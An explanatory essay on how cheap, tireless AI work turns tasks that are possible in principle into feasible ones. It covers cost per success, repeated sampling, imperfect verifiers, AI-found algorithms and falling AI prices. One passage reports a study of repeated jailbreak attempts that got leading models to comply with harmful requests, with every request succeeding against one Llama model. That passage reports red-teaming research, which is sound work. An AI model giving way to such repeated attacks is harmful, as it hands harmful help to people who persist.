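# How cheap, tireless AI changes which problems are practically solvable

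## Possible in principle, feasible in practice

A task is possible in principle if a known kind of procedure would complete it, given enough time, money and patience. It is feasible in practice if someone would accept the cost and the wait. Many tasks have only ever been possible in principle. A historian could read every letter in a national archive to find one name, and a programmer could check every line of a forty-year-old banking system for one kind of mistake. Neither job requires a new idea, but almost nobody does them.

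Language models, the AI systems that read and write text and computer code, now do some work of this kind at low prices, in many copies at once and without getting tired. This makes some tasks feasible that were previously possible only in principle. How much difference it makes to a given task depends on what was stopping people from doing it, so it helps to start by imagining a worker whom nothing stops.

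### Turing's clerk

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), many thousands of people in business, government and research did this work before automatic machines took it over. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing explained the digital computer by describing a human computer who follows fixed rules from a book and may not deviate from them in any detail. Turing gave this worker an unlimited supply of paper and did not mention wages, deadlines or boredom.

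Logicians set aside limits on time and patience because they wanted to know which problems rote work can settle at all. They call a procedure "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula always holds by working through every combination of true and false for its variables. The test succeeds on any formula "given sufficient time, tenacity, paper, and pencils", but it is unworkable in practice beyond a few variables because each added variable doubles the length of the table. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and forty need more than a trillion, which would take a person about 35,000 years at one row a second.

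*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) puts the limits back by giving the clerk only a feasible amount of paper and a feasible number of steps. From this it derives a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) with a feasible limit on its running time. Computer scientists usually take "feasible" here to mean that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Feasibility in the everyday sense depends on the price of clerks, but this standard does not, because it concerns only how the work grows.

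### Cole's Sundays

The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked on factoring the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1, a problem that was solvable in principle but hard in practice. The French friar Marin Mersenne had listed the number among the primes in 1644, but Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, by a method that does not reveal the factors. Mathematicians therefore had reason to think that factors existed, and they could search for them with school arithmetic, dividing the number by one candidate after another until a division left no remainder.

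The smaller factor turned out to be 193,707,721. Mathematicians already knew two facts about the form of such numbers' factors that rule out most candidates, but about 720,000 remain up to that number. One person testing them for ten hours a day, at six minutes each, would need about twenty years.

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, reports sifting the first sixteen million numbers for a factor "without result", then searching for the *sum* of the two factors instead. Cole had collected a table of facts about the number's remainders. Each fact eliminated about half of the possible factors, but about three-quarters of the possible sums. According to the draft reconstruction *How Cole factored 2^67*, this left about 48 series of numbers to search, and the answer was the 288th entry in one of them. That makes roughly 14,000 candidates, and further sifting removed most of them,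 although compiling the table must itself have taken a long time.

Cole's calculation is usually said to have taken "three years of Sundays", or about 156 days. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces this figure to a single source, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who wrote that he had asked Cole in 1911. Historians tend to distrust Bell's stories, and later retellings stretched this one to twenty years of Sunday afternoons. Cole's paper gives the method but not the hours. The figure is therefore hearsay, though Corry does not doubt that the calculation took a great deal of work.

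Today anyone can repeat the result by typing a short command into the mathematics programs Mathematica or Sage, and *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) reports that the factors appear almost instantly. Sage seems to compute the factors rather than look them up. A reply to randyh's question *how does sage factor a Mersenne number?* (2016) points out that Sage takes about as long to factor 2^67 − 5, which would not be in a stored table of Mersenne numbers.

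### Wages, calendar time and persistence

In 1932 another American mathematician, Derrick Henry Lehmer, built a photoelectric machine that tried ten million candidate numbers in a few minutes. Lehmer estimated that a man working ten hours a day, at six minutes a trial, would need a hundred thousand days, or about three hundred years, to do the same job "if he did not get stale", in the words Corry quotes.

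That comparison combines three limits. The first is wages, since somebody has to pay for a million hours. The second is calendar time. A thousand people could have shared the work and finished in a hundred days for the same total pay, so an employer with enough money can often overcome this limit if the task can be divided. The third is persistence, Lehmer's "stale". People faced with dull work and a small chance of success lose concentration, give up, or never start. Paul Seelhoff, the German schoolteacher whose methods Cole built on, complained in 1886 that sifting candidates by exclusion is monotonous and requires great attention. In the same paper, a slip in his worked example led him to declare a composite number prime.

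Persistence and wages are separate limits on what work gets done, though they are easy to confuse because enough pay will keep most people at a dull task for a while. The essayist Venkatesh Rao distinguishes them in *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, using the example of a box of cheap, barely documented electronic parts that had sat unsorted in a workshop. Learning to use a fifty-cent part isn't worth $30 of effort, though it might be worth 25 cents of effort. But Rao also describes having only a few hours a month of the right frame of mind for such chores, and those hours go to taxes and bills. The parts fell below what Rao calls a "patience threshold for human attention", and they stayed in the box until GPT-4, an OpenAI model, read the packing list and wrote the documentation. This is one hobbyist's experience, and Rao suspected that OpenAI was charging less than the query cost to run,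 but it is a clear example of a task that nobody was going to do at any realistic wage.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and companies charge for its use by the token. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. An attempt is one independent run at the task. If an agent uses two million tokens in an attempt, at $10 per million tokens, the attempt costs $20.

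AI relaxes all three limits, to different degrees. Users pay for tokens instead of wages, and for many tasks they pay less. Work takes less calendar time if the parts of a task don't depend on one another, because a thousand copies of a model can then run at once. Cole's candidates could have been divided among a thousand clerks, but a proof whose tenth step depends on its ninth could not, and a cell culture that needs a week to grow will still take a week. AI relaxes the limit on persistence the most. A program starts its five-hundredth attempt exactly as it started its first, whatever happened in between, though a model may still lose track of the task partway through one long attempt. If a human checks the output, the checking brings back wages, delay and boredom.

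### The cost of a success

Suppose an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is (c + v)/p. Trying repeatedly is worthwhile when the result is worth more than that.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the same formula but can leave out the checking term because they test models on questions with known answers. In their version, c is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, plus any charges for outside tools. When a model never succeeds, p is zero and the cost per success is infinite. They also compare the cost per success with the cost of hiring a human expert who would almost always get the answer right, and take the lower of the two.

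The formula makes strong assumptions: attempts are independent, p stays constant, and the checker never passes a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Real attempts are often not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When p is not known in advance, a long run of failures is also evidence that it is lower than hoped.

Suppose an agent succeeds on average once in 500 attempts, and each attempt costs $20. If a program can check the answers for free, a success costs $10,000 on average, though about 37% of such searches will have found nothing after 500 attempts. If a person must check each attempt for $100, the average cost of a success rises to $60,000, of which $50,000 pays for checking. The table shows how two kinds of improvement change these figures.

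| | c | p | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $100 a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 1/500 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Attempts ten times cheaper | $2 | 1/500 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
| Success ten times likelier | $20 | 1/50 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

When checking is free, cheaper effort and greater ability have the same effect on the total cost, but greater ability saves much more when a person has to check the attempts. Even if the attempts were free, checking 500 of them would still cost $50,000. A more able agent lowers that cost because it produces fewer failures to check.

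### Cheaper effort and greater ability

A fall in c and a rise in p make different tasks feasible. A fall in c helps only where p is already above zero, by making it practical to get past obstacles that were merely tedious. This is why security specialists distinguish friction, which slows an intruder down, from hard barriers, which more effort of the same kind does not overcome. A rise in p can make tasks feasible that no number of the earlier attempts would have finished.

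Most evidence about AI mixes the effects of price and ability. A new model usually changes both the price and the success rate, and letting a model reason for longer makes each attempt more expensive but often more likely to succeed. Erol and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, which had very cheap tokens, and o1, which had more expensive tokens and was trained to reason at length before answering. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the expected cost of a correct answer was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1. (Both figures allow a human expert to take over wherever the expert is cheaper.) For adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini was cheaper, at about 0.005 cents per correct answer compared with about two cents for o1.

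The history of factoring shows the same mixture. If an attempt means testing one candidate, Cole's new method raised p by leaving fewer candidates, and electronic computers later cut c. Faster arithmetic alone did not get very far. Electronic computers had been around for more than two decades by 1970, but the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that it was then barely possible to factor "hard" 20-digit numbers, about the length of Cole's. Factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming commonplace in 1980, and by 1990 the record was 116 digits. Machines also became faster, but Pomerance attributes the doubling in length during the 1980s to a better algorithm, the quadratic sieve. The choice of software still matters a good deal. In an informal comparison, *Time to factor big integers Python and Mathematica* (2025), a Python library took 1,066 seconds to factor one 77-digit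 number, and Mathematica took 21.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a rough scale that measures AI ability in human time. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would need to carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder because the longer a model works on something, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. Evaluators have since begun to measure a related quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

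Ngo's definition counts only the humans' time. Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he expects that the bottleneck will usually be doing a task at all, and that a system able to do it will need a negligible share of the world's computing power. In the formula, this means expecting p to rise quickly from nearly zero to nearly one, so that c hardly matters. That may well be right for routine office work. But if an AI solves a problem only once in 500 attempts, whether it "can do it" depends on who is paying and who is checking, and a rating in hours of expert time leaves both out. The scale also gives the same rating to very different tasks. An expert might need a month to summarise ten thousand pages, or a month to design a new kind of instrument. A thousand copies of an AI could each write part of the summary at the same time, but most of the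 instrument's design has to wait until somebody has understood how the instrument works.

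## What repeated attempts can and cannot solve

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of success. A 50% chance takes 693 attempts, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600.

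The value of p varies enormously within real collections of problems, and for some problems it is zero as far as anyone can tell. Testers therefore can't find the right number of attempts once and use it for every problem. The table gives the chance of solving five imaginary problems.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
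| 1 in 10 | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 15% | 35% | 55% | 73% |

In each row, success goes from unlikely to nearly certain within about two columns. The average success rate rises much more slowly, by roughly 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts, and never exceeds 80%.

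In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a range of mathematics and programming problems. They measured "coverage", the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Smaller models gained proportionally more. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competition programming problems, and Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

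All these models are long obsolete, including the eight Pythia models that were the exception to the pattern. When Brown and colleagues tried them on the programming problems, none solved a single one in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Ten thousand failures make it unlikely that p is above about 1 in 3,300, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, but they don't prove that p is zero. A problem with p at one in a million would look the same, and it would be practically unsolvable on most budgets.

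Success rates also vary widely in frontier research. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that the system had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. That percentage does not distinguish unsolved problems that needed a few more attempts from those that no number of attempts would have solved.

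### Why steady gains come from uneven problems

Brown and colleagues found that their curves often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect. This is odd because the formula for a single problem is exponential. Each extra batch of attempts multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same fraction, so that chance should soon become negligible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

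The simplest case is a set of problems in which p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the set gives the share still unsolved after N attempts, which is 1/(N + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides the failures by about ten. The chance of failing on a single problem eventually falls much faster. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The average falls more slowly because, once the agent has solved nearly all problems of that difficulty, the remaining failures are mostly problems with much smaller p, which an even spread always includes.

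Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large N the failure rate falls in proportion to N^(−b), and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, many more problems are very hard, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

They checked this on Pythia's attempts at 128 MATH problems and on attempts to "jailbreak" several leading models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they should refuse. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each individual problem, as the formula predicts. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct was the only jailbreaking target whose average failure rate didn't follow a power law. It fell faster because every harmful request worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there was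 no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Testers can therefore forecast what many more attempts would achieve by making a modest number and estimating how p is distributed. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which they equate to saving between 99% and 99.99% of the computation. But the forecast also depends on how p is distributed below the smallest value the testers could measure. If p is exactly zero for some problems, the real curve flattens while the forecast keeps rising.

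### When the check lets wrong answers through

A problem counts toward coverage if any attempt produces a right answer, but someone still has to identify that answer to use it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer for 82.9% of MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.44% within 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer per problem without the answer key, using majority votes or a second model trained to score answers, their largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it fails on problems where right answers are rare, which are the ones extra attempts were supposed to help with.

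A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test, a proof checker or a person. Suppose 0.1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. A million attempts would produce ten times as many of each, and the proportion would still be about 9%. A search that stops at the first accepted answer would take about 91 attempts on average, and that answer would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

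A stricter verifier or a more able model would make accepted answers more reliable. If the verifier passed only 0.01% of wrong answers, about 91% of accepted answers would be right. A model that was right 10% of the time would do about as well with the original verifier. Even with the original model, the original verifier helps someone who plans to read everything it accepts, because they would read about eleven attempts for each right answer instead of a thousand. At $100 a reading, that cuts the cost of checking from $100,000 to $1,100.

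Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass their tests are still wrong. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that each come with a few tests. They generated at least 200 solutions per exercise with each model, kept those that passed, and ran them through a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many weaker models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, so no number of attempts would let such a model match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

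Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one that passed a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because models solve the easy exercises early and a pass on one of the remaining hard exercises is more likely to be false. When the penalty for an error exceeds the value of a success, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero. The exact numbers are specific to 2024 models and small exercises, and they assume that the search returns the first program that passes, with no further review. The ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but not to proof checkers, which Stroebl and colleagues treat as free of false positives.

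### Problems of unknown difficulty

For most unsolved problems, nobody knows p, or even roughly how much work a solution would take. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, models this situation. It assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed amount of resources, D, and that anything less achieves nothing. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D might treat every order of magnitude between the lowest plausible value, x, and the highest, y, as equally likely. The chance that an amount z is enough is then log(z/x)/log(y/x).

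Suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $1,000 to $1 billion, with the cost equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between them. A budget of $10,000 then has a one in six chance of being enough, $1 million has an even chance, and each further tenfold increase adds another sixth. Cutting the cost of the work tenfold has the same effect as a tenfold larger budget, so across many such problems, each tenfold cut would make roughly another sixth of them affordable.

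Failure changes these odds. If $1 million has been spent without success, only three factors of ten remain, and the next one has a one in three chance of success. It also costs another $9 million, so the chance per dollar is much lower than at the start. The model assumes that the problem has a solution. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the chance of success by the probability that it does. If that probability is one half at the outset, it falls to one third after $1 million of failure, and the next factor of ten has only a one in nine chance.

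Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields of research. If a field has many problems, with difficulties spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude and benefits unrelated to difficulty, then each doubling of total effort should bring roughly the same benefit. This holds approximately whether researchers start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort, start with the easiest ones, or work on all of them at once. The pattern does not hold near the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

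The model assumes that people don't know how hard a problem is, but for some tasks they do. Cotton-Barratt describes a problem with a known slow solution that takes 100,000 units, and possibly a quicker one that nobody has found. A large share of the probability is then concentrated at 100,000. Reading every letter in an archive is similar, because anyone can estimate the hours required. Price cuts achieve little on such a task until one makes the known method affordable, and then the whole task becomes feasible. A steady fall in the price of AI work could therefore produce gradual gains on research problems and sudden gains on routine work.

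### Searches, sequences and shared mistakes

Some tasks grow so fast that a much larger budget hardly helps. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys to try, so a thousand times the budget (about 2^10) extends an exhaustive search by only about ten bits, for example from 60-bit keys to 70-bit keys. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10^19 years, and a thousand times as much hardware would reduce that to 10^16. A language model rarely searches blindly, because it uses what it knows to skip most of the possibilities. But if part of a problem can only be solved by blind search, the work for that part grows just as fast for a model as for any other searcher.

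Work whose steps depend on each other runs into a different limit. Suppose a task has 100 such steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Only about 0.6% of complete runs contain no mistake, so a success takes about 169 runs on average, or nearly 17,000 steps. If a verifier checks each step before the next begins, the model repeats only the steps it got wrong and needs about 105 steps in total. Many copies could make the 169 runs at the same time, but the answer would still take at least as long as 100 steps done in sequence.

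*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much such checks help in tasks where a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error. Without checks, a reliable agent has to repeat each step enough times to be confident in the result. Longer tasks require more confidence per step, so the number of calls to the model grows somewhat faster than the number of steps. A perfect check after each step removes that extra growth. If checks are expensive, it is cheaper to check every few steps and redo all the steps since the last check when one fails. The paper derives a formula for the best interval between checks. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the formula correctly predicted the cheapest interval at every checking cost tested.

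Repeated attempts also don't help when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model's average success rate is 1% per attempt on each of two sets of problems. In the first set, each problem has a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt, so 500 attempts per problem would solve more than 99% of the set. In the second, a tenth of the problems have a 10% chance, and the model misunderstands the rest in the same way every time, so 500 attempts per problem would solve only 10% of the set, and 5,000 would solve no more. Running more copies of the same model with the same instructions won't correct a shared misunderstanding, but a different model, a hint or a different approach might.

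*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort between them. An attempt may fail because the approach was bad or because the problem is hard, and the solver has to weigh the effort of finding new approaches against persisting with old ones. Anyone running an agent 500 times also has to choose between retrying an approach and looking for a new one.

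### Can more time replace more ability?

Several attempts by a weaker model can sometimes solve more problems than one attempt by a stronger model, and at a lower cost. Brown and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Lite using the same agent software. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.70% for $51. With equal computation, the smaller of two Llama-3 models also produced a correct answer for more problems than the larger one on MATH and on a set of formal proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on competition programming. Luck probably explains part of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, because the answers are often short numbers and a model can hit many of them by chance in 10,000 guesses.

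Extra time may substitute for knowledge better than everyday experience suggests. A student who has never studied calculus won't pass a calculus exam by sitting in the hall for a week, but a week is only about 56 times as long as a three-hour exam. Given a few years and enough paper, a clever student might work out a good deal of calculus. Nobody has watched a person work on one problem for a thousand years, so everyday experience can't show what that much time would achieve.

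That student would be building on partial results, which repeated sampling does not do. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues and of Stroebl and colleagues, each attempt starts from scratch. The results therefore probably understate what an agent could do with the same computation if it kept notes and checked its intermediate steps. But they also make repetition look more effective than it is, because people had already solved the test problems and had written the tests for many of them.

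Most of the disagreement comes down to whether a problem breaks into steps that are each within the worker's reach. If it does, and something can check the steps, even a slow or mediocre worker can make a lot of progress by persisting. But if one step needs an idea that the worker has almost no chance of having, extra time on the other steps is wasted. It is often hard to tell which kind of problem it is before someone has solved it.

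### A better algorithm can move the limit

In October 2026, AI-discovered algorithms broke two speed limits that people had failed to beat for decades. One was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The other was for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by the classical methods. Researchers had sped both up only slightly, by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Many believed that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered, and they used that belief to argue that many other problems could not be solved much faster either.

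*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences.

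Earlier researchers had shown that both problems can be solved by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only a small selection of the entries in the product matters. The usual fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm builds on a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. The new algorithm skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries. This would save little with most fast methods, but it works here because of special properties of an algebraic identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, that Coppersmith's method uses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. More time on those identities might never have helped, and the one that worked had been in print for over forty years.

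The new algorithms will not speed up anybody's software for now. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% even if it had no extra overhead, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous". Even without overhead, the method would be twice as fast only for a list of about 10^376 numbers. The theory has changed, though, because the exponents 2 and 3 were not real barriers. The problems known to be equivalent to these two now have faster algorithms as well. Other problems, such as deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line, had only been shown to be at least as hard. This work gives no faster algorithms for those problems, but the old argument that none exists no longer holds.

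Later that month, an algorithm also overturned a conjectured limit on a problem much closer to exhaustive search. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, any algorithm for it would need at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c > 0, so a thousand times more computation would only ever allow a fixed number of extra variables. Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic independently found a similar algorithm. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model produced the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. At $10 per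 million tokens, that output would cost $140, not counting any failed attempts.

The practical gain is again small. In OpenAI's bound, the exponent per variable falls by only about a fifth as the formula grows from a million variables to a billion billion. Practical solvers for such formulas use conflict-driven clause learning instead, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it.

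Gasarch had drafted the reasons for believing in all three limits two years earlier, and he published the draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first was that many people had tried to beat them and failed, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Like a model's repeated failures, this was stronger evidence about the approaches people had tried than about the problems themselves. Gasarch now suggests 1.5 as a possible new floor for the 3SUM exponent, though an AI may get below that too.

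## Measured prices of AI work

### The price of an old ability

In January 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, a million questions would have cost $300,000 with o3 and $400 with Luna.

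In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests over three years. The tests covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster on mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold a year) than on game puzzles (7- to 10-fold). The rate of decline was 75-fold a year when a model first reached a score, but 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

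These estimates measure the cost of answering a question, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI used prices per million tokens and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

The 13-fold figure, like Erol and colleagues' cost per correct answer, leaves out the cost of checking. If someone earning $30 an hour spent one minute checking each science answer, the total cost per question would have fallen only from 80 cents to just over 50 cents.

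Prices also differ from costs. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Cheaper chip rental doesn't seem to explain the latest cuts. Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) reported in October that token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, but Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) reported that the price of renting AI chips rose over the year.

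Prices have fallen more slowly by other measures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks prices across the whole market, weighted by use, instead of the price of the cheapest model at each score. It finds that prices fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, with ability, speed and a few other features held constant. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, and the list prices of models already on sale hardly fell at all. Most of the saving therefore goes to customers who switch to newer models, and many of them spend part of it on more capable models.

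Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds no clear fall in the price of a completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as tokens became cheaper. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated speed of the price fall changed considerably. The choice of test can matter as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues' finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

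All these methods show that the price of a given level of AI ability is falling, but a 13-fold drop per year is near the top of the plausible range for someone buying finished work. That rate best fits customers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model and can check its answers at almost no cost.

### The price of the newest ability

The philosopher Toby Ord has looked at what people pay for the best AI performance available. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he tried to separate two effects of training a model to reason. The model may do better with the same number of tokens, and it may learn to make good use of many more. Developers pay for the training once, but someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model is used.

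Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model, which he assumes was its starting point. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the new model would have scored 6 percentage points higher with the same number of tokens. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of the AIME contest.

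This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the two effects are hard to separate. The longer reasoning was useful only because of the training, so this doesn't mean the old model could have made 82% of the gain by thinking for longer. But the extra ability did make each answer much more expensive.

Two months later, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had published a chart of the time horizons that several models reached on software tasks at different levels of spending. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an "hourly" cost, where the hours are those a human expert would need for the same tasks.

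At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half. These prices are for work that fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that the cost of the most advanced work is rising faster than task length.

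The hourly figures are probably too high. METR's chart shows the spending limit per task, and many tasks cost far less. If a model needs a $10 limit to reach a one-hour horizon but a one-hour task typically costs $1, Ord's method gives $10 an hour. Ord also points out that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimated from o1, an older and expensive model. The rising trend relies heavily on those models, so the evidence for it is weak. There is better evidence that a single model becomes less economical near its limit.

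Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord considered only models that were among the best at release, so his comparison can't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. The paper estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to better chips, more concise reasoning and small models trained to imitate larger ones.

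The price of the newest AI abilities can rise while the price of existing ones falls. In the imaginary example below, the longest task that AI can do becomes four times as long each year, the newest ability costs six times as much as the last one did when it was new, and the price of every existing ability falls by 90% a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Human cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
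| 1-hour task | $100 | $10 | $1 | $120 |
| 4-hour task | impossible | $600 | $60 | $480 |
| 16-hour task | impossible | impossible | $3,600 | $1,920 |

The hourly cost of the newest ability rises from $100 to $150 and then to $225, as Ord fears. But AI becomes cheaper than a person for the four-hour task about five weeks after it can first do the task, and for the 16-hour task after a little over three months. Ord is right that such a trend would make practical use lag increasingly far behind the records, but the lag would stay short for years. If prices fall fastest just after a new ability appears, as Roodman and Bye found, the lag would be even shorter.

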